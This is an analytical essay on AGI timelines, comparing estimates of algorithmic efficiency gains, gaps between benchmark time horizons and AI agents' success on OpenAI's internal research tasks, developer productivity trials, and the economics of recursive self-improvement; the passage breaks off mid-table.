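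Better software can also increase spending on chips. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* argues that if new methods let each chip do more valuable work, companies have a reason to buy more chips, especially when the same methods also improve their best models. By contrast, many people expected demand for GPUs to fall after DeepSeek trained strong models cheaply.

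The build-out therefore doesn't show that AGI needs more chips than are already installed, though it does suggest that AI companies aren't confident enough in a purely software route to stop buying. Dettmers considers the build-out reasonable given how fast use of AI is growing, but he warns that the chips will become a liability if new ideas improve AI more than scaling does. He points to Moonshot and Z.ai, two Chinese companies whose models came close to the best with far fewer resources. If a company like that built the first AGI, it would be strong evidence that the world already had enough chips.

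## How far better software can stretch the same chips

If every chip factory closed tomorrow, AI companies could still improve their models on the chips they already own by finding methods that get more out of each operation. If software efficiency tripled every year, then after ten years those chips would do the work of nearly 60,000 times as many chips running today's software. At 30% growth a year, the multiple would be about 14. Well-informed people have defended both rates, and much of the difference comes from what they count.

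### How researchers estimate software efficiency

Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes two methods in a review of the estimates. One is to pick a level of ability, such as a test score, and list the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. If the first took 10^24 operations and another took 10^23 a year later, efficiency rose tenfold in that year. The other is to fit a formula to many models, relating their ability to their compute and release date. Any improvement linked to release date in the formula counts as better software.

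In 2024 Ho and colleagues used the second method on hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency became the standard estimate.

Their formula assumes that all developers have equally good software on any given date, which is false. If the companies with the best methods also train the largest models, the formula can't separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill argued that true progress might be as much as nine times slower, and Ho concedes that this objection to his own paper could be devastating.

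The first method requires fewer assumptions but often relies on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. This is probably because OpenAI already had better methods than Grok's developer. Treating the difference as one month of progress would imply that efficiency grows by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year.

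### Catching up and moving ahead

The highest serious estimate comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he applies the first method to models from 2023 to 2025. He gets 60-fold a year when he weights the ability levels by his own judgment, and 16-fold when he takes the median. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

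One critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weak methods, so later models looked efficient by comparison. When Scher recalculated without them, the weighted figure fell to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic's other complaint still stands, since the growth rate ranges from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year depending on the level of ability.

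A bigger problem when the hardware is fixed is that Scher measured *catching up*, which means reaching an ability that some model already has. Developers often catch up by *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher" model. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. But someone had to train the teacher first. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it can't by itself produce a model better than the best one so far.

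Falling prices raise the same difficulty. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price available at the time. Between April 2024 and October 2025, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of that fall came from competition and cheaper hardware, so the paper removed these effects by looking only at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. It attributes the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

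That figure applies to running models, not creating them. If it held for three years, the same chips could run 27 times as many copies of an equally capable model. The rate varies with the level of ability, since prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The cost of running the newest models on these tests stayed flat or rose, because they are larger and reason for longer.

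| Estimate | What it measures | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining compute | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining compute | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining compute | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Training compute to catch up | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's current guess | All training compute | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
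| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model | 3-fold | – |

Ho is uneasy about his own guess of tenfold a year, because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design. He thinks much of the gain came from better data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the text, generate more of it with other models, and pay experts to write examples. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress, though, so he isn't sure that data can explain all of it.

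### Gains that appear only at large scale

The other explanation comes from experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

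They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the network design it replaced. Together, all the changes they tested, including this switch, made a small model 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and *mixture-of-experts* designs (which use only part of the network for each token) brings the total to about 76 times. Ho's team had found a gain of 22,000 times for the same period.

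Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested whether some methods save more as training runs grow. They defined a method's gain as a function f of compute rather than a fixed number:

compute needed with the new method = C / f(C)

Here C is the compute the old method needs for the same result. If f is constant, the new method saves the same proportion of compute in every run, but if f rises with C, the method is more useful to whoever has more chips.

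Experiments compared LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, the largest with 20 to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A transformer without the refinements made since 2017 improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one. The refinements therefore save a roughly fixed proportion of compute, while the switch from LSTMs to transformers saves a larger proportion as scale increases.

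Extending these curves to the training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 operations, makes the switch to early transformers worth a factor of 352. The other scale-dependent change was a correction. A 2020 rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues told developers to put most extra compute into larger models, and Hoffmann's team showed in 2022 that data should grow just as fast. The mistake cost little in small runs, but correcting it was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Everything else came to 2.6:

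352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Two changes, which improved efficiency 352-fold and 3.7-fold, account for 88% of the reconstructed 3,360-fold gain, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. The total gain is equivalent to 2.1-fold growth a year from 2012 to 2023. Ho's figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large.

Some of what looked like software progress came from buying more chips, which weakens the frozen-hardware argument. Suppose every developer had switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM had grown tenfold by 2025, the standard method would show a tenfold improvement in software, although nobody had improved the software. That kind of growth would stop if chips were frozen.

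New methods would also be harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent improvement may look modest in a small test, so researchers can miss it unless they can run large ones. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale.

The 88% figure is shaky, though, because it extrapolates about five orders of magnitude from LSTM experiments that used under 10^17 operations. The two changes still accounted for most of the gains when the team varied the key slope by 25% in either direction, but the exact multipliers depend on that slope. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on data. Ho adds that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale dependence would.

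The result also gives some hope to people who think only an idea is missing. The transformer was a software change, and on the largest machines of 2023 it improved results as much as using hundreds of times more compute would have. If somebody found a comparable improvement tomorrow, the chips already installed would deliver its full benefit immediately.

### What the gains consist of

Steven Byrnes argued that a gaming PC could run an AGI, but he is not very impressed by recent progress in language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that changes to the core learning method since the transformer and Hoffmann's correction have improved training efficiency by less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He credits mixture-of-experts designs with a factor of two or three, and five other well-known refinements with a combined factor of less than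 1.5.

He sorts the remaining progress into four groups. The first is methods that let models handle much longer texts, which he considers very important but can't quantify. The second is tuning programs to particular chips, and the third is better data. The fourth is new kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which give models new abilities instead of reducing the compute needed for old ones. Ho and a co-author estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute, but these models take more compute to run, which matters if chips are scarce.

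Tuning can speed up a program only so much, because a chip can't exceed its peak speed and a number can't take up less than one bit. Byrnes thinks tuning might make a crude first program 20 times faster on a given machine, but only about 3 times faster if engineers have already spent many months improving it.

Byrnes also rejects Dario Amodei's well-known 2025 guess that efficiency grows about fourfold a year, which would multiply it by about 16,000 over seven years. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, its utilization might fall from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. That takes real work, but anyone who has already counted the extra chips shouldn't also count a 1.5-fold software gain. Amodei knows far more about training language models than Byrnes, who says he has no experience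 of it. Amodei may also have meant only the recent rate. Still, Byrnes's point about double counting is right for anyone who multiplies growth in chips by growth in efficiency.

As a check, Byrnes uses Karpathy's *nanochat*, a small program for training language models. In January 2026 Karpathy used it to exceed GPT-2's score on a set of tests for about $73. By his reckoning, which Willison (2026) reproduced, OpenAI had spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

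6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (tuning) × 8 (better data) = 600

These factors are guesses that he chose to fit the total. If they are about right, software and data together improved 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. Excluding the gains from better data, the rate is about 1.4-fold a year.

### Progress on the same machine

The most direct evidence comes from cases where people kept the hardware or the task fixed and changed only the methods. In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt a tiny network that LeCun's team had built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Using modern training techniques, he cut its errors by about 60% without changing the training images or making the network slower to run. To reduce errors much further, he needed more data or a larger network.

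The *NanoGPT speedrun* is a public contest with stricter rules. Contestants race to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

Most of the speedup in the NanoGPT speedrun came early. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* puts the record at 3 minutes in January 2025, after contestants had adopted many existing techniques. METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken straight from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas made it another 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the contest made it another 1.6 times faster.

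Later gains have been small and hard to find. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described how a group of Yale students tried dozens of ideas that failed before one cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. By June, an automated research system from the company Recursive had reached 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*. The record fell from 3 minutes to 77.5 seconds in 17 months, a speedup of about 1.8-fold a year.

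The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* gives METR's rough estimate that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of work. At that rate, doubling the speed takes about 1,100 hours, or a little over half a working year. That much work costs little compared with a data center, but the model here is tiny, and anyone can test an idea on it in minutes.

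The contest began with a program that was already well tuned, so its results leave out some earlier gains. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) estimates that the time needed to train GPT-2 on fixed hardware fell about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. Part of that gain came from getting more operations per second out of the same chip, which has a limit. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* counts only operations, with data and model size fixed, and finds a 1.6-fold gain a year. Including better data and better use of it raises that figure to about 2.2.

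These rates may not carry over exactly to large models. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, says some of the tricks probably won't work at larger sizes. Others do, including Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that came out of the contest and later helped train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Older kinds of software show that progress on a fixed machine can continue steadily or fade. According to METR, the chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 on the same hardware. Gurobi, a program for solving scheduling and planning problems, became only 1.4 times faster over four yearly releases from 2022 to 2025, whereas programs of its type had once roughly doubled in speed every year.

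### Frontier ability on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, GPT-4, which Epoch estimates had about 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% on GPQA Diamond in June 2023. Ten months later, Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium scored 33% with 14 billion parameters.

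More recent measurements cover open-weight models of any size, many of which need far more than one card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that open models trailed the best closed models by about three months in October 2025 and by four months on average between January and May 2026. Developers of small models often tune them to well-known tests, so the real gap is probably wider. *How far behind are open models?* found that they were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions. If the 2025 lag has held, a gaming card can now run models that match the best models of late 2025 or early 2026 on public tests and somewhat older ones in real use.

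This is good evidence that running a model takes much less hardware than creating the first one of its kind. It is weaker evidence about how much software would improve if the hardware stayed fixed. The small models improve so quickly partly because they learn from large ones, which companies train on ever more hardware. If the large models stopped improving, the small models that run on a gaming card would catch up with them and then improve more slowly.

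### Three years without new chips

Suppose software efficiency triples each year and the number of chips stays the same. After three years, effective compute will have grown 3^3, or 27-fold. If physical compute also quadruples every year, effective compute will have grown 12^3, or 1,728-fold. Under Hoffmann's formula, the 27-fold increase cuts a model's avoidable error by about 40%, and the 1,728-fold increase cuts it by about two-thirds.

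The 27 assumes that the whole software gain survives when compute stops growing. If a share s of the gain, measured in logarithms, depends on larger training runs, what remains is:

three-year gain on frozen chips = 27^(1 − s)

The last column of the table shows how long the industry would take to make the same progress if software and compute together grew 12-fold a year.

| Assumption | Software gain per year | Gain after three years | Time at 12-fold a year |
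|---|---|---|---|
| The whole gain survives | 3.0 | 27 | 16 months |
| Half depends on larger runs | 1.7 | 5.2 | 8 months |
| Gundlach's rate from the speedrun | 1.6 | 4.1 | 7 months |
| 88% depends on larger runs | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2 months |

The last row is too pessimistic. Gundlach and colleagues' 88% is the share that came from scale-dependent methods, but those methods also helped small models, so only the part that came from growing compute would disappear. The first row is probably too optimistic, for the reasons Byrnes and Gundlach give. A 4- to 27-fold gain seems a reasonable estimate for pretraining, although Ho's guess of tenfold a year would give 1,000-fold if none of it disappeared. If the true gain is that high, the most likely reasons are better data and new kinds of training.

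Longer forecasts are even more sensitive to the rate of software progress. With a fixed stock of chips, a 300,000-fold increase in effective compute, the size of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, would take 11 or 12 years if software efficiency grew threefold a year and 27 years if it grew 1.6-fold. Brain-based estimates of training compute change just as much. The calculation that today's chips could do the equivalent of 10^32 operations in under a year assumed threefold gains every year since 2020. With 1.6-fold gains, the same chips would need nearly 40 years.

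However, freezing the number of chips wouldn't immediately freeze the size of the largest training run, since GPT-6 Astra used under 2% of the world's stock. One developer with the whole stock could train on about 60 times as many chips as OpenAI did, enough for about three more years of fourfold annual growth. In practice, different companies own the chips, keep them in different places and need many of them for customers and research. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, not for final training runs or serving users.

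None of these rates includes another discovery as large as the transformer. A 352-fold gain equals more than 12 years of progress at 1.6-fold a year, and it could be applied to existing chips immediately. The strong form of the hardware claim, that the chips already installed are enough to create AGI, therefore depends much more on finding such an idea, perhaps with AI doing part of the research, than on the steady improvement that most estimates measure.

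## Whether test scores predict real work

Forecasts of AGI within a few years rely heavily on tests, which need tasks that somebody can set up in advance and a program can grade. Much ordinary work doesn't consist of such tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing how often AI agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them, and Google followed in October. The agents' success rates at both companies are much lower than one would expect from METR's time horizons.

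### What OpenAI's researchers give to agents

The first figures appeared in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI grouped its researchers' tasks by how long a person would probably have needed, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several groups. But in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had stepped in at least once. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed much of the work that is hardest to judge.

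In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update extended the series to October and gave the share of tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run, 35% of tasks launching one, and 25% of tasks writing code to serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. In broader categories, agents scored 69% on communication, 58% on analysis and 43% on research infrastructure between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete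 nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

Agents did worst at writing code for serving models, even though engineers can test that code, so these figures don't fit the idea that AI does well wherever a computer can check the result. The reason may be that such code has to fit into a large existing system. Task length may also explain some of the difference, since checking on a training run is probably a short task.

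OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. The two are compatible, because the intern works under human direction and the goal didn't specify a success rate. But anyone who read only the announcement would have overestimated what the agents could do alone.

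### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's new model, contained a chart much like OpenAI's, though for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used both charts to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

He then used the rule of thumb that converts Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR's 80% horizons to estimate what the benchmarks would have predicted. The predictions were roughly six hours for Google, which was 41 times too long, and roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which was 33 times too long. He found that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, had overestimated real task lengths more than a hundredfold.

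Naam raised the OpenAI figure to 16 minutes to allow for failures that the model didn't cause. Sometimes researchers give an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, or the agent's tools break. METR's testers try to remove such problems before testing a model, so a fair comparison has to allow for them.

The size of this allowance matters a lot at 80% success, because if a fifth of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. As a rough estimate, fitting METR's curve to the two October figures in the table, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. (The match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because this calculation makes no allowance for impossible tasks.) If 10% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be 26 minutes, and if 20% were, it would be 44 minutes. That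 is only a twelfth of the nine hours the benchmarks imply, so Naam is right that the adjustment doesn't remove the gap.

### How much of the gap comes from different units

An hour of work on METR's test isn't the same as an hour of work at OpenAI. METR's contractors are skilled but new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a 16-minute task there could be up to 160 minutes on METR's scale. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to as little as 3.3-fold at OpenAI, and from 41-fold to as little as 4.1-fold at Google.

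The correction factor could be anywhere from one to ten, because OpenAI describes the lengths only as the time a human would take. Naam reasonably treats the remaining gap as the important result, but most of the 33-fold difference could come from the units.

Naam's criticism weakens some forecasts more than others. Kokotajlo thinks AI needs an 80% horizon of a year on METR's scale before it can take over software engineering, although few programmers' tasks last that long. That requirement already leaves a lot of room for the difference between test tasks and real ones, so adding Naam's 33-fold correction would count some of the same difficulty twice. The correction applies in full to forecasts that assume an AI with a one-week horizon can do a typical employee's week of work.

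The benchmark side of the comparison is uncertain too. Naam's nine-hour figure comes from a rule of thumb, and an error of five index points would double or halve it. METR's direct measurements have wide margins of error. Lee reports that David Rein of METR stressed that the result for Claude Opus 4.6 was "extremely noisy".

An AI's time horizon also depends on how reliable the AI has to be. Marcus points out that METR doesn't publish horizons for 95% or 99% success. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, and extending METR's curve to 95% success gives a horizon of about five minutes. That is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that a strict enough standard can reduce an AI's horizon to minutes on tidy test tasks too.

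### Which tasks people choose to delegate

Researchers chose which tasks to give OpenAI's agents rather than assigning them at random, and their choices may have changed as they learned what the agents could do. OpenAI warned that this could explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

Agents' measured success rate could double just because researchers learn which tasks to give them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that agents complete 50% of tidy two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of messy ones, and never improve. If tidy tasks make up about a third of what researchers delegate in March and nine-tenths in October, the measured success rate rises from 23% to 46%.

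A change in the mix of tasks could also hide some of the agents' improvement. Suppose agents improve from 30% to 80% on tidy tasks and from 10% to 30% on messy ones, while researchers grow more ambitious and cut the share of tidy tasks from 65% to 32%. The measured rate again rises from 23% to 46%, but with the original mix it would have reached about 63%.

The second example seems closer to what happened, because OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but the two-hour tasks can still become vaguer or harder over time. The measured improvement is therefore more likely to be too small than too large. However, agents' success rate would probably be lower on a random sample of researchers' work, because people presumably avoid delegating many tasks they expect an agent to fail.

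Richard Hanania, a writer who thinks of AI as a normal technology, used Naam's main chart to reply to a critic who had argued for very short timelines from METR's time horizons and similar trends. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who share his view prefer to look at market indicators. Those indicators don't depend on which tasks researchers delegate, but they are slow to reflect new abilities.

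### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's most important claim is that AI performance on real work is falling further behind benchmark scores. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's published percentages partly support him. The table applies METR's curve to both the March and October figures.

| Horizon in OpenAI's own work | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
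|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The length of real tasks that agents can complete 50% of the time grew almost as fast as it did for test tasks, where it has recently doubled about every four months. The length of real tasks they can complete 80% of the time seems to have barely grown. That would mean agents became much better at longer tasks but still failed too many short ones to reach 80%. This could happen if some failures, such as those caused by broken tools or unclear requests, have little to do with a task's length.

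The 80% row is much less reliable than the 50% row. The tasks in both of OpenAI's groups take at least two hours, so a 16-minute horizon is far outside the range of the data used here. Rounding in the published percentages could move either of the 80% figures by about four minutes, which is more than the difference between them. The 80% horizon could therefore have more than doubled, or have fallen by about a quarter. Naam worked from OpenAI's full chart, so his estimate is better than this one, but five months is a short time to identify a trend.

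In METR's results, the 50% horizon doubled from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose by only four minutes. Two months later, Mythos Preview more than doubled the 80% horizon, so a line drawn through the first two models would have wrongly suggested that reliability had stalled. Performance on real work could also jump after seeming to stall, although nothing guarantees it.

Anthropic has not released comparable data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its agents show the same pattern.

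### A fixed delay or a slower trend

Whether the gap is constant or growing matters more for a forecast than its size today. If real work always trails the benchmarks by the same factor, it follows the same trend with a fixed delay:

delay = doubling time × log2(gap)

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Removing a tenfold difference in units leaves less than two doublings, or about seven months. METR's first paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, also allowed for a tenfold error in its measurements. It argued that even then, in under a decade agents would be able to do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. At the seven-month doubling time METR used then, a tenfold error would add 23 months to the forecast.

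If real work improves more slowly than test scores, the delay keeps growing. For example, if test tasks double in length every four months and real tasks every eight, a 33-fold gap becomes 93-fold after one year and 264-fold after two. The eight-month figure is only an illustration. The next table compares the two cases at 80% success, starting from October 2026.

| Length of task | Benchmark trend: 8.8 hours, 4-month doubling | Constant gap: 16 minutes, 4-month doubling | Growing gap: 16 minutes, 8-month doubling |
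|---|---|---|---|
| One working day (8 hours) | already reached | June 2028 | early 2030 |
| One working month (167 hours) | March 2028 | November 2029 | late 2032 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | May 2029 | early 2031 | mid-2035 |

With a constant gap, AI can do both the month-long and the year-long task 20 months after the benchmark date. With a growing gap, the delay is almost five years for the month-long task and six years for the year-long one. METR's Joel Becker made a similar point in a 2025 talk that AI Engineer summarizes. He showed how a hypothetical slowdown in compute growth from 2028 would greatly delay when AI could do month-long tasks, even though the curves with and without the slowdown look much alike at first.

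OpenAI's 50% figures give a less extreme result. If the time horizon starts at 2.2 hours and doubles every five months, agents would have an even chance of completing month-long tasks by about May 2029. The four-month trend, starting from METR's reported 40 hours, reaches that point in July 2027. A delay of around two years seems better supported than a delay of five or six, mainly because the evidence for a much slower trend comes from a few months of data at the less reliable end of the curve. A two-year delay would still move many forecasts of "next year" to the end of the decade.

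### METR's trials with experienced developers

Success rates also leave out the time people spend explaining tasks, waiting and fixing mistakes. In early 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR measured this directly in a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. Most of the tasks took an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

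Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They knew their projects well enough to work quickly without AI, while the models had no information about the projects' unwritten standards. The programmers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they spent a lot of time reading and correcting code that they then threw away.

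The trial was small and used models that are now far out of date, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps programmers today. Its most lasting result is that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up, which is a reason for caution about surveys of how useful AI is. Infobae reports that in one such survey at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. A preference that strong probably reflects a real benefit, but it doesn't measure how large the benefit is.

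METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial finished 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits finished 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because the trial had started to miss the tasks where AI helped most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Some also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR decided to redesign the experiment. The problem will get worse as AI improves, since a fair trial needs people willing to work without it.

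### From more code to finished software

Even when AI speeds up individual tasks, the result may not be much more finished software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per developer did double. The share that the company later reversed did not rise, which is evidence that the extra code was not simply bad. However, developers could also have raised the count by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

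Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A simple model shows how both numbers can be true. If AI lets people write code 2.8 times as fast, and writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, the total speedup is:

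1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.3

The other 64%, which includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it, takes as long as before. Even if writing code took no time, releases could rise by only about 56%. The 36% was chosen to fit the two results, and the researchers didn't measure it. Some of the extra code may also have gone into projects that nobody finished.

Agents can also take over reviewing and testing, so the limit isn't permanent. But a forecast based on coding tests alone would miss the limit. For a model that writes code well to produce finished software, all the slower parts of the work must improve too, and tests measure those parts least.

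## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

People with the shortest AGI timelines expect progress to accelerate through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Because this works through software, it could raise effective compute much faster than companies add chips. It is the most plausible way for the chips already installed to become enough for AGI. Without it, at the usual estimates of software progress, an improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would take a decade or more on the same hardware.

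AI already helps with AI research, as ordinary computers always have. But a short timeline requires *self-sustaining acceleration*, the term *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses for AI progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and chips stays the same. The paper shows that even fully automated research can slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. An explosion of intelligence is therefore not guaranteed, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person would "unquestionably" lead to one.

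### When progress feeds itself

Suppose AI does all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips, and it takes 12 months to double software efficiency. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, but the easiest improvements are gone, so the next doubling takes more work. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 months and just under 7 months. If each takes three times as much work, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows.

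Growth feeds itself if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before, or equivalently, if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency. Economists express this as a *return to research* greater than one. During steady progress, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

In most industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers. That pattern may not hold for AI, because better AI systems could help with AI research. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse cite studies of computer vision and other software in which doubling the research effort generally did more than double performance. But those fields are much narrower than AI research as a whole, and some of the data covered only a few years.

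In the fast version of the example, the doublings take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time for one trip around the loop has to shrink rapidly toward zero. A company has to train a new model before that model can do any research. If training always takes at least three months, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite within a finite time.

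### How far research labor can replace compute

AI researchers also need compute for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the number of AI researchers rises tenfold while the compute for experiments stays fixed, many may have to wait for results.

Economists usually model this with a *CES production function*, which stands for constant elasticity of substitution. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research. Its standard form is:

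R = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is the effective research effort, K is compute for research, L is the combined labor of people and AI, and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labor can replace each other. If σ is above one, plentiful labor can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below one, the scarcer input limits R.

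For example, suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and labor then increases tenfold. If substitution is easy, with σ = 2, research effort becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or 4.3 times what it was. If substitution is hard, with σ = 0.5, it becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8 times what it was.

| Ease of substitution | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (σ = 2) | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
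| Medium (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
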